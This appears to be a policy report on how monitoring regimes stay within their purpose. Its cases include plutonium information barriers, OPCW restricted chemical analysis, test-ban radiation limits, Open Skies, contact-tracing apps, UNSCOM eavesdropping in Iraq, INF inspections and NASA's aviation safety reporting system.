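The Census Bureau's point about questions it never asks also applies to instruments. If a detector never records a fact, nobody can leak it, demand it in court or find another use for it years later. Technical scoping limits a regime through what its instruments can record or report, not only through rules on use.

The main advantage of technical scoping over a promise is that it still protects old data after the rules change. When Congress lifted the secrecy of the census in 1942, officials could use answers from 1940 because the forms were still on file. If the Bureau had kept only state totals, the repeal would have exposed nobody who had already answered. Technical scoping offers less protection for the future, since a government can install a different instrument, but the government would have to start collecting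 from scratch.

Some instruments that people call narrow actually record everything and hide most of it from the operator, so only a password or a rule protects the hidden data.

### An information barrier for plutonium

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, a six-year effort to let inspectors verify material from dismantled nuclear weapons. Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the two countries would place the material under IAEA monitoring irreversibly and indefinitely, even while its form was classified. Ordinary safeguards equipment would have shown inspectors the material's exact weight and isotopes.

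American, Russian and IAEA experts worked together to design an information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design.

Suppose a closed container arrives that supposedly holds plutonium from a warhead. The operator puts it in front of two detectors. One measures the energies of the gamma rays, which differ from isotope to isotope, and so gives the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. The other counts neutrons that arrive in bursts, mostly from plutonium-240 nuclei splitting by themselves. More bursts mean more plutonium-240, and the ratio then gives the total weight. If the neutrons indicate 170 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio is 0.06, the weight, ignoring minor isotopes, is

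$$170 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{0.06}\right) \approx 3{,}000\ \text{g}$$

These numbers are invented. For a real component, they would be classified.

A computer does this calculation inside a shielded cabinet with tamper-indicating seals. The shielding stops electromagnetic signals from carrying data in or out. The software sits on chips that nobody can rewrite. The computer has no hard drive and holds the secret measurements only in memory that goes blank when the power goes off. The operator can't type anything, because the only controls are switches that select a calibration, a background reading, a check with a test source or the real measurement. If somebody intrudes during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the "security watchdog" cuts the power, which erases the data.

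The computer then compares its results with three agreed conditions. The container must hold plutonium, the ratio must be below 0.1, as in the plutonium that weapons makers prefer, and the weight must exceed a threshold. The experts had not yet set the threshold in 2001 and expected it to vary between inventories. If it were 2 kg, the invented container would pass all three tests. A one-way link carries the answers to a display, where the inspector sees a yes for each test. The measurements of 3,000 grams and 0.06 are lost when the machine shuts down.

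American laboratories built one prototype in 1999 and another in 2000, which measured a real weapon component in front of a Russian delegation. Engineers demonstrated a later version in 2009, seven years after the Initiative ended, but by then no inspector had used the equipment to verify a stockpile. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) says fear of leaks kept every method of authenticating warheads out of practical use for over half a century. The barrier's clean record therefore doesn't show whether it would hold under pressure.

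### How much the answers give away

A single yes or no carries at most one bit of information. If the inspector beforehand gives a yes the probability *p*, the answer tells him on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is one bit when he considers both answers equally likely. When he is already 99% sure of a yes, it is only 0.08. The owner of the plutonium should therefore ask for a threshold well below the real weight, so that an honest yes surprises nobody. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) proposes a privacy measure based on the same idea, in which the loss of privacy depends on what the inspector learns, what he knew before and which design details the owner wants to protect.

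Repeating a measurement with a perfect instrument would reveal nothing new, but real instruments have errors, and these can leak information. Suppose the readings scatter around the true weight in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 kg, the threshold is 4 kg, and 84 out of 100 readings of the same item give a yes. About 84% of a bell curve lies above one standard deviation below its centre, so the item weighs about 4.2 kg. An inspector who is allowed to repeat measurements can therefore estimate a secret weight near the threshold from the yes-or-no results alone.

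He can do it much faster if he can change the threshold. Suppose he knows that the weight is between 2 and 10 kg. He asks whether it is above 6 kg, then above 8 or 4 kg depending on the answer, and so on, halving the range each time. After *n* answers the remaining range is

$$\frac{8}{2^n}\ \text{kg}$$

which is less than 8 grams after ten answers. Measurement error would blur the last steps, but he could repeat those. Each answer would comply with the rule that inspectors see only a yes or a no. Even thresholds that vary between inventories could leak a little. If the same type of component passed at 3 kg in one store and failed at 5 kg in another, the inspector would know its weight to within 2 kg.

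The parties therefore have to fix the questions as well as the form of the answers. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a newer kind of barrier, for which the parties agree beforehand which parts of the signal to measure, for how long and with which statistical tests. Software that nobody can rewrite helps to enforce such an agreement. But the American prototype of 2000 measured six attributes instead of three, which Langner and colleagues present as evidence of the concept's versatility. That versatility is a risk for the owner of a secret, because each extra attribute lets inspectors ask another question about it.

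### Why neither side can trust the box

Inspectors who cannot see the measurements cannot tell whether an instrument's answer is genuine. An instrument that always showed yes would protect the owner's secrets perfectly. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) warns that a compromised information barrier could leak secrets to the inspectors or clear fake warheads. The host therefore fears a leak when the inspectors supply the equipment, and the inspectors fear a rigged result when the host does.

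The host and the inspector both want to examine the device, and one side's examination can undermine the other's. The host has to certify that the device is safe near a weapon and neither stores nor transmits secrets. The inspector has to authenticate it, or confirm that it works as agreed. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), certification may give the host intrusive access with no inspector present, which is "a prime opportunity for tampering".

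The trilateral design partly addressed the risk that the equipment would behave differently during a secret measurement. In an "open" mode, the inspector could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the raw data. The circuits that controlled secrecy were connected to the measuring equipment only through the power supply, so the equipment received no signal that could trigger different behaviour. At the 2000 demonstration, the Russians chose one of the unclassified samples for a second measurement in secure mode, to check that the answers stayed consistent.

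This shows that the box works on unclassified samples. Those samples may be quite unlike a weapon component, and the inspector cannot check a more realistic one without learning the secret. The prototypes also had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostics. Langner and colleagues suggested a private display that would show error codes to the host. A one-way link was meant to reassure the inspector that the host was not tampering, but the inspector would have to trust the link.

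Modern electronics make the problem worse. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* points out that nobody can yet completely inspect digital hardware with features smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. Privacy-preserving checks on AI chips would face the same difficulty. The paper instead uses simpler analogue circuits that count only the neutrons arriving within agreed time windows. In the experiment, the device accepted highly enriched uranium and rejected a fake made of depleted uranium. This result is promising, but a government that wants to keep its warheads would have more reason to cheat than a laboratory does.

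### Chemical analysis with a restricted library

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already use a restricted instrument in the field. They check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, partly by visiting ordinary chemical factories. The owners worry, much as German and Japanese fuel manufacturers did in the 1960s, that an inspection could reveal how they make their products.

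Under the treaty text quoted in the OPCW's *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, inspectors at these factories take samples for the narrow purpose of checking "for the absence of undeclared scheduled chemicals". Scheduled chemicals are those on the Convention's lists. The inspectors inject a sample into a machine that separates its compounds, breaks up their molecules and weighs the fragments. The pattern of fragments works like a fingerprint, and software searches a library for a match.

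A company can require inspectors to run their instruments in what the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* calls "restricted" mode, also known as "blinded" mode. Inspectors then cannot use the large commercial libraries that would identify most ordinary compounds, and must rely on the OPCW's own database of about 5,000 chemicals relevant to the Convention. If a paint manufacturer uses a secret solvent, the instrument detects it but the inspectors do not learn its name.

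The restriction seems to apply to the comparison, since the OPCW says the machine records the pattern of each compound in the sample. Anyone who obtained the raw file could search it against a different library. The sample itself is a bigger loophole, because it still contains everything the software ignored. Inspectors split each sample into eight portions, give one to the inspected state, use two on site and set aside five in case outside laboratories need them. The confidentiality of those five portions depends on rules about custody and disclosure, as it does for census forms. Restricted mode therefore protects trade secrets from the inspector at the machine much better than from an organisation determined to find them.

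### Radiation measurements under the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, provides for on-site inspections to supplement a worldwide sensor network. Inspectors would look for debris from a recent nuclear explosion by measuring gamma rays. An ordinary gamma-ray spectrum, a graph of how many rays arrive at each energy, could also show uranium or plutonium from secret military work at the site.

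The treaty's Protocol therefore lets the inspected state restrict measurements to the presence or absence of relevant radiation. *On-Site Inspection RadioIsotopic Spectroscopy (Osiris) System Development* (Caffrey, Egger and colleagues, 2015) reports that a working group of the treaty's members agreed on 17 isotopes, including iodine-131 and caesium-137. *Initial recommendations for restricting gamma-ray spectrometry measurements of radionuclides for on-site inspections*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes two ways to enforce the list. Engineers can record the whole spectrum and limit what the machine reports, or restrict the spectrum before the machine records it.

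Osiris, an American system, used the reporting method. Its operator saw a bar chart of the 17 isotopes and a few natural ones that helped show the detector was working. But the 2015 version saved the spectra to disk, and its filter was entirely software. Caffrey and colleagues planned to encrypt the files and remove a built-in device that could display spectra. Encryption would help against a curious inspector, but whoever held the key could still search the files for plutonium.

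A British prototype called CHAOS aims to retain less data. Britton (2019), in *CHAOS during an OSI*, claims that its restricted mode records "zero information" about other isotopes, and that the display can be as simple as a traffic light. The accompanying slides by Britton and Davies (2019), *CHAOS During an OSI*, describe encrypted internal storage as well as a full data stream that passes through temporary memory. An inspected state would want to check what data reaches the encrypted storage.

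Even when the spectrum is cut down to narrow windows around the 17 isotopes, it can reveal other materials. Some gamma rays leave only part of their energy in the detector and register at lower energies than they really have. Radiation from uranium can therefore show up in a window meant for another isotope. Britton and Davies warn that an analyst could learn something about sensitive materials from this background. They also imagine a state arguing that it would break its NPT commitments by allowing measurements at any energy where uranium or plutonium leaves a signature. That would leave a human analyst no part of the spectrum to examine.

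So the machine may have to interpret the spectrum by itself, and it can make mistakes that nobody sees. Caesium-137 and iodine-132 produce peaks so close together that a calibration error of 0.9% would lead the machine to identify one as the other. When Britton and Davies ran a commercial program on 250 spectra of fresh fission products, about 10% of the results contained severe errors.

Osiris did better in its tests. It found 98.1% of the treaty-relevant isotopes that were present and wrongly reported 3.8% of those that were absent. If those false alarms were independent, a sample with none of the 17 isotopes would still set off at least one

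$$1 - 0.962^{17} \approx 48\%$$

of the time. Clean soil would probably give fewer false alarms than the complicated spectra in the tests, and inspectors would look for a pattern of several isotopes before accusing anyone of a nuclear explosion. But with an ordinary detector they could simply look at the suspicious peak.

The 2019 slides still listed the required level of restriction as "not yet defined", and the CTBTO's *On-site inspection* describes how the organisation is building its inspection capability through field tests until the treaty enters into force. The restrictions have therefore never been tested with an inspected government that had something to hide, or with an inspector who badly wanted to see more.

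Osiris also shows how easily engineers can repurpose a narrow instrument. They adapted its software from a chemical weapons detector by removing the references to chemical agents, changing the isotope libraries and recalibrating it. This was not function creep, because they did it openly to make a new product, but it shows that the limit was in an editable list. CHAOS also accepts different settings, and its developers suggest using it for forensics, although nobody is supposed to be able to change its software after installation.

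### Open Skies limited sharpness, not targets

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, let its 34 members make unarmed observation flights over each other's territory with sensors of "predefined resolution", as Lawfare puts it. Ordinary cameras were limited to a resolution of 30 cm, roughly the size of the smallest detail an analyst could make out.

In May 2020 US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. He complained about Russian restrictions on flights and alleged that Moscow "appears to use Open Skies imagery" to help target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe, the Arms Control Association reported. The Association's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (2020) reports that Russia repeatedly denied violating the treaty. NATO disputed the claim that Russia's use of the images endangered American security,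 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The published evidence does not settle whether Pompeo was right, but the resolution limit could not have prevented what he described. At 30 cm, a person seen from above is little more than a dot. A power station measuring 300 by 150 metres covers

$$\frac{300}{0.3} \times \frac{150}{0.3} = 500{,}000$$

such dots, which is plenty for somebody choosing where to aim a missile. The limit kept people and fine details of equipment out of the pictures, while anything the size of a building stayed in.

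Russia also has satellites, so the flights probably added little to what it could already see. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Open Skies* reports that many Western officials and analysts considered the flights more useful for building trust than for gathering intelligence. Governments could also show the pictures to others, whereas they usually keep satellite images secret to hide what their satellites can do. *Turbulence in arms control*, from the Finnish research institute FIIA, counts 22 flights over Russian territory in the first phase of the war in Ukraine. Any member could use the pictures to expose a troop build-up, but they could also help a member plan an attack.

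### Contact tracing without a list of contacts

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many countries used phone apps built on a design that Apple and Google released in May 2020. Each phone broadcast a random-looking number over Bluetooth and changed it every ten to twenty minutes. It recorded the numbers nearby phones broadcast and kept them for about two weeks. A user who tested positive could upload the keys that had generated their phone's numbers. Other phones downloaded those keys, checked them against their stored numbers, and warned their owners if the matches showed long enough contact.

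The health authority's server held the keys of infected users but no record of whom they had met, so police had no central contact list to seize. They might still have shown that two people had met, but only by obtaining both phones and extracting the data.

Singapore's TraceTogether app was designed differently, so the authorities could link the numbers to people once a user had uploaded their phone's log. The government had assured users that the data were for contact tracing only. In January 2021 it disclosed that police could demand the data for criminal investigations, and parliament then limited this power to serious crimes. As with the Danish DNA database, legislators addressed the new use after it had begun. Authorities in other countries faced the same temptation with the Apple–Google apps, but there was much less data for police to request.

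In April 2021 Apple and Google blocked an update to the contact-tracing app for England and Wales that would have asked infected users to share the venues they had checked into. The update was technically possible, but the companies' terms banned such apps from collecting location data. A rule, rather than the Bluetooth design, kept the app narrow here, and two private companies enforced it against a public health service. This privacy left health officials with less information, since the system could warn people that they had been exposed but did not show researchers where the virus was spreading.

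### What a narrow instrument misses

If the plutonium barrier's purpose had been to count warheads, a state could easily have cheated on the inspection. Three yes answers show that a container holds enough plutonium of the right kind, but not that the plutonium came from a weapon, so a state could submit spare plutonium and keep the warhead. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes an alternative in which inspectors compare each object with a template, a warhead they accept as genuine, but every later comparison is worthless if the template is fake.

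An analysis restricted to the OPCW's database can miss a banned chemical that is not in it. Adding more entries will never completely solve this, because one of the Chemical Weapons Convention's categories covers an infinite number of chemicals (Blum and Mamidanna, 2014, *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*). A chemical used as a weapon may also be missing from the Convention's lists. Those lists did not yet name the Novichok nerve agents when somebody used one against Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Member states added them the following year.

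Instruments that find the unexpected tend to collect indiscriminately. The IAEA's swipe samples, for example, pick up whatever dust is in a room. The OPCW changes its method with the situation. In routine factory inspections it looks for scheduled chemicals, but when it investigates an alleged attack it may analyse samples for any chemical. Whoever chooses the type of inspection therefore also decides how much the chemists may find out.

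## International ownership, shared data and fixed end dates

A government that ran a monitoring regime alone could quietly change the inspectors' instruments and settings. The usual remedy is to have many governments run it together. But "international ownership" covers three separate arrangements, and a regime can have one without the others.

The most noticeable arrangement is who employs the staff. An inspector who depends on a defence ministry for his salary and next job has good reason to tell it what he saw. If an international body pays him and forbids him to take orders from home, the ministry would have to recruit him as a spy to get that information, which is riskier for both.

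Who receives the data also matters. A government that holds the data alone can find a new use for them without telling anybody. If all members receive the same data, none gains an advantage, and a state that disputes a finding can repeat the analysis. But many more people can then misuse the data.

Who can change or end the mandate also matters. If a change needs the consent of governments with conflicting interests, a proposed use that would help one against another will probably be rejected. This is the main reason to expect international regimes to stay within their original purpose, but it protects only against uses that somebody has to propose.

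### A network that hears more than bombs

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, is building a worldwide network to detect them. The plan, according to CTBTO (2025), is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* gives the numbers for each type of sensor:

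| Sensor | Stations | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 (50 primary, 120 auxiliary) | Vibrations in the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80, of which 40 also detect noble gases | Radioactive particles and gases in the air |

Seismic stations can locate an underground explosion within hours, but a large conventional blast also shakes the ground. Radioactive gas that drifts past a station days later can show that the explosion was nuclear. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reports that 307 of the 337 facilities had been certified by November 2025. The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

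Most of these instruments detect more than nuclear tests, unlike the test ban's restricted gamma-ray detectors. A seismometer, for example, records earthquakes and quarry blasts as well as bombs. Secrecy doesn't limit the data's use either, because the centre in Vienna offers both raw and analysed data to all signatories, which numbered 188 in July 2026, according to CTBTO (2026).

### How tsunami warning became a second use

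On 26 December 2004, an earthquake off Sumatra set off a tsunami that killed more than 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean. The Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning* reports that 78 stations in the test ban monitoring network detected the earthquake. Indonesia and Thailand were among the affected countries that received the data, so a lack of readings was not their main problem. India could not receive the data because it had refused to sign the treaty.

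Members had discussed civil uses for years and agreed on very little. In 2002 they released old recordings to a British seismological centre, but a proposal to warn airliners of volcanic eruptions made no progress. After the tsunami they called a special session, and on 4 March 2005 they approved tests with tsunami warning centres.

The arguments at that session were largely about function creep. Some governments feared that the organisation would turn into a disaster-warning service before the treaty was even in force. Others read the treaty as allowing data to go only to member states, while the United States pointed out that it did not explicitly forbid sharing data with others. Brazil and Argentina objected because they thought a round-the-clock service would give the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, one less reason to ratify it. The decision, published by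 CTBTO (2005), addressed the first worry by stating that the contribution "must not divert or change" the work of building the verification system.

Members adopted permanent rules in November 2006, after twenty months of tests and debate. CTBTO's *Standard Agreement on the Provision of Data for Tsunami Warning Purposes* (2007) lets a warning centre use the data only for tsunami warnings and forbids it to pass them on. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, must approve the centre, and the agreement ends at once if UNESCO withdraws its approval. Data from an auxiliary seismic station also require the host country's consent. If the treaty enters into force, its members must review the whole arrangement.

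Tsunami warning is an unusually clear case of an agreed second use, as this report defines it, because governments discussed the danger of drift beforehand, put the new use in writing and limited it. CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning* lists 23 centres in 22 countries with such agreements, the most recent with Peru in December 2025. It claims that the data can arrive up to three minutes sooner than data from some other sources.

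But tsunami warning was an easy case because hardly anyone stood to lose by it, so it is better evidence that members can approve a good use than that they would stop a bad one. It also made further uses easier. The organisation now offers data for tracking radioactive leaks after a nuclear accident and lets researchers use selected data to study whales and monsoons, although most observers in Vienna doubted in 2005 that tsunami warning would set a precedent. The organisation advertises these uses in its factsheet, so the expansion is not creeping in Koops's sense.

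The limits in the tsunami agreement apply to the warning centres. A signatory's own data centre already has the raw readings, and nobody in Vienna can see what it does with them. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States, which had not ratified the treaty, was getting monitoring that its own intelligence network could not provide. In 2017 two of the ocean stations recorded an unusual sound from near the last known position of the *San Juan*, a missing Argentine submarine. Using the recordings to help find the submarine was humanitarian, but a navy might study such recordings for other reasons. Open data prevent one government from monopolising new uses, but they also let every government try its own.

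### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had no staff of its own and relied mainly on people whom governments lent to it and paid.

*Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reports that the Commission supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full existence Iraq had hidden until 1995. Because Iraq was moving evidence to hide it from the inspectors, the Commission began to intercept the radio messages that directed the concealment.

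American newspapers revealed the eavesdropping in January 1999. The same units guarded Iraq's weapons and Saddam Hussein, so messages about one also contained information about the other. A US official and another source told the *Wall Street Journal* that a device used in 1998 sent intercepted messages by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which relayed some of them to the Commission, according to The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*. Press reports also claimed that the information had helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. American officials confirmed the interception, said the Commission had asked for it and blamed Iraq for using the same people to guard its weapons and Saddam, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

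In March, Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* a second and worse operation, which the Commission's chairmen had not known about. Inspectors monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites by camera. At first someone had to collect the tapes in person, but from March 1996 radio relays carried the pictures to Baghdad. The technicians who built the relays, on loan from the United States, were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the relays to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. One inspector said the Commission had no interest in "the troop rotation policy" of an Iraqi army corps.

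The officials who planned this wanted a separate channel so that their access would not depend on a multinational body that might stop operating. They had considered the damage to arms control if anyone found out, but thought discovery unlikely. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed the encrypted transmissions and guessed what they were. British intelligence intercepted his message about them and in May 1997 asked the Americans for an explanation, but apparently did not get one.

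Gellman relied on documents and unnamed sources. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led the Commission until 1997, was sceptical of the story, saying that Iraqi technicians were always taking the relays apart and would have found the antennas. His successor, Richard Butler, declined to comment, but associates quoted him as saying that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan denied any knowledge of the operation.

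Listening for hidden weapons was within the Commission's purpose, but the results then served a military aim that the Council had never approved. That is close to function creep, especially since officials called the extra intelligence a "windfall". If the report is right, the hidden antennas plainly broke the rules. They served another purpose from the first day, and those responsible made sure nobody could object.

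### What the successor changed

The Security Council had kept control of the mandate throughout, but the Commission lacked control over its own staff, and through them it lost control of the data. Russia and China could veto a new mandate, but they had no chance to block the antennas because they did not know about them.

Amorim's panel, which the Council had set up to review the inspections, recommended fewer borrowed staff and "one-way only" dealings with intelligence services, which could give the inspectors tips but get nothing back. In December 1999 the Council replaced the Commission with UNMOVIC. Under the plan in United Nations (2000), most of UNMOVIC's staff would be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to seek or take instructions from any government. It could use experts paid by governments only in special circumstances and with its chairman's express approval. One official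 would receive all intelligence from governments, except what went to the chairman, and would share sensitive tips only with people the chairman named.

The break with governments was real. The UN did not have to tell the British government whom it hired, so in 2002 a British minister could tell Parliament only that seven Britons worked there full-time "as far as we are aware".

Making the inspectors UN employees could not prevent every leak to intelligence services. A UN employee could still secretly work for one, and the relays would have been just as useful to spies if the UN had bought them from a compromised supplier. The plan also let the inspectors tell intelligence services what information would interest them, which would reveal what the inspectors didn't know.

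The UN also could not have shared everything with all its members, as the test-ban network does, because Iraq was a member and could have emptied a building if it had advance notice of an inspection. Sharing with everyone works for seismic readings because a state cannot hide an explosion after the waves have left. It would be disastrous for a search of hidden stores or for a census.

### Inspections that stopped on schedule

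A regime can also avoid drifting because its founders decide in advance when it will end. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Each side could inspect the other at short notice, with an allowance that shrank over time. According to International Information Programs, a US government information service, it was 20 inspections a year for three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, so each side could make at most

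$$3 \times 20 + 5 \times 15 + 5 \times 10 = 185$$

such visits. Counting other kinds, such as visits to watch the destruction of missiles, the United States made 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states made 540. Inspectors also kept permanent watch outside a missile plant in Magna, Utah, and another at Votkinsk in Russia.

The inspections ended at midnight on 31 May 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect, although the treaty had no end date. The previous December, the parties had signed rules for closing the permanent inspection posts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.-Russia Sign Agreement To End Medium-Range Missile Inspections* (2000). The ban stayed in force, and both sides still had to report changes in their data, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

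INF Treaty inspectors worked openly for the other side's government, so they lacked the independence that the UN later wanted in Iraq. But their hosts knew they were not neutral and could watch them accordingly. Each government also had its own inspectors in the other's country and could retaliate if the other side abused its access.

The end date made it harder to use the inspectors for another purpose. Once the permanent posts had closed, a government that wanted to do so would have had to negotiate a new agreement. An end date does less to protect information already collected, because inspectors take their notes home.

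Ending the inspections also had a drawback. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of having tested a forbidden cruise missile, neither government still had the right to carry out inspections. Russia denied the accusation, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. The old inspections might well have missed the missile anyway, since they covered only agreed sites.

### New START lost its inspectors first

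New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Unlike the INF inspections, these ended early. The two governments agreed to halt them during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to restart them, according to NTI, an American non-proliferation group. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to respect the limits but stopped taking part in verification.

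When New START expired on 5 February 2026, there had been no inspections for nearly six years. Russia had offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but the United States did not formally respond before the deadline (FAS, *The Aftermath*). Hours after the treaty ended, he called for a new one instead (Sasipornkarn 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*).

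There is still no replacement. In October the Kremlin's spokesman called the situation extremely dangerous and said talks were urgently needed, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* ("Russia warns of a dangerous gap"). Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that Trump wants China included, but that China, which has far fewer warheads, is reluctant. According to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article from a Russian state outlet, the three presidents met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, though such a statement does not restore inspections.

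New START is at best a weak example of successful narrow monitoring. There is no public sign that its inspections acquired a new purpose, but one party stopped them when relations worsened, so its record does not show that the regime could have resisted function creep under pressure.

### Whether a veto protects the purpose

A veto lets anyone who would suffer from a new use refuse it, but it also lets one government block a repair to the regime. The test-ban treaty, for example, cannot enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. In March 2005, 33 of them had, and by July 2026 only 35 had, partly because Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the other nine ratify, the organisation can detect a suspicious explosion but cannot carry out an on-site inspection.

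A little arithmetic shows why such rules fail so easily. Suppose each of the 44 states is 98% likely to ratify and they decide independently. The chance that all of them do is

$$0.98^{44} \approx 41\%$$

so even a treaty that almost everybody wants would probably fail. Governments do influence each other, so the real odds differ. But the rule blocks good and bad proposals alike, and only the very popular ones get through.

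Nuclear safeguards were easier to fix because the IAEA's Board could reinterpret existing agreements without asking every state to sign again, but this led to a long dispute over the Agency's mandate.

Inspections in Iraq took far longer to restore. Inspectors left on 16 December 1998, and the Security Council needed a year to agree on a successor. Amorim's panel warned that every month without inspections made it harder to know what Iraq had, and that the loss of confidence "could become irretrievable". The new inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002, four months before the American-led invasion. The Council dissolved their organisation in 2007. According to Herald Scotland, there had been talk of making it a permanent inspectorate, but this did not happen.

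A veto protects whatever happens by default when governments can't agree. In an open-ended regime the monitoring continues, so one government can keep it going after the reason for it has gone. If the regime has an end date, one government can let it expire while it is still needed, as happened with New START. A veto also protects only the parties that hold one. Asylum seekers had no vote when the European Union's lawmakers opened a database of their fingerprints to the police.

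The tsunami agreements avoid some of this by allowing the second use to be ended on its own. Either the CTBTO or a warning centre can cancel with three months' notice, after which the centre must still keep the data it has received confidential. The stations would continue monitoring for nuclear explosions.

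## Aviation safety records and truck tolls: data largely closed to enforcement

Some monitoring regimes depend on information that people can stop giving. If an airline pilot misreads an altitude and nobody notices, the only record of the mistake may be the pilot's memory. An aviation authority that punished pilots for reporting such mistakes would soon hear of very few. The agency running such a regime therefore has a selfish reason to refuse harmful new uses of the data. A census office has a similar reason, because it needs public trust to get truthful answers.

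Using safety reports for enforcement can lose a regulator far more than it gains. Suppose 100,000 people a year report mistakes, the regulator uses one report to suspend a pilot, and the news makes 5% of the others stop reporting. The regulator gains one suspension and loses about 5,000 reports a year. A prosecutor might still want to use the report, because he would get the conviction and someone else would lose the information. The incentive to keep reports coming therefore protects the data only if the people who rely on it can refuse requests from those who don't.

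### Why American pilots confess to NASA

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

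The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, first tried to collect safety warnings from them itself. On an early form, it promised to take no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days, except for recklessness, crimes, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and accidents. But pilots had to send their reports to the agency that could suspend them or take away their licences.

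In April 1976 the FAA and NASA, the American space agency, started the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), according to NASA. NASA also does research on aircraft, but it does not license or fine pilots. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes NASA's role as a buffer between the people who report safety problems and those who police aviation. The system still met scepticism at first.

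Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can send reports. The paper form has a strip with the reporter's name and address, which NASA stamps with the date and sends back as a receipt. NASA's analysts may telephone the reporter with questions before returning the strip. They then remove the names of people and companies, and any other identifying details, before the report goes into a public database.

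The database holds two million accounts of mistakes with no names attached. Even if Congress opened it to the police, the old reports would be as well protected as if the names had never been recorded.

A federal regulation cited in the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* also prohibits using the reports, "or information derived therefrom", in any disciplinary action, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. The FAA has since replaced this guide to the programme with a newer edition, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

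The regulation protects the report but does not give the pilot immunity. If radar shows that he strayed into closed airspace, the FAA can bring a case using the radar data. He can then produce his stamped strip to avoid the penalty, provided he filed the report within ten days. According to NASA, the violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.

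The law firm Shackelford notes that the waiver covers only the sanction, so the finding that the pilot broke the rules stands. It says some pilots call the waiver a "get out of jail free" card.

The waiver gives pilots a reason to report mistakes that the FAA has probably noticed already. They gain much less by reporting mistakes that nobody saw, so confidentiality matters more for those. The database therefore probably overrepresents errors that pilots feared somebody had spotted, and it is a poor guide to how often each kind of error happens.

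### Two million reports

The system received over 106,000 reports in 2023, about 290 a day, and more than two million in all, according to NASA, which also says that nobody's identity has ever been breached. If breaches were independent accidents with a constant probability, a record of none in two million would put that probability, with 95% confidence, below about

$$\frac{3}{2{,}000{,}000} = 1.5\ \text{in a million}$$

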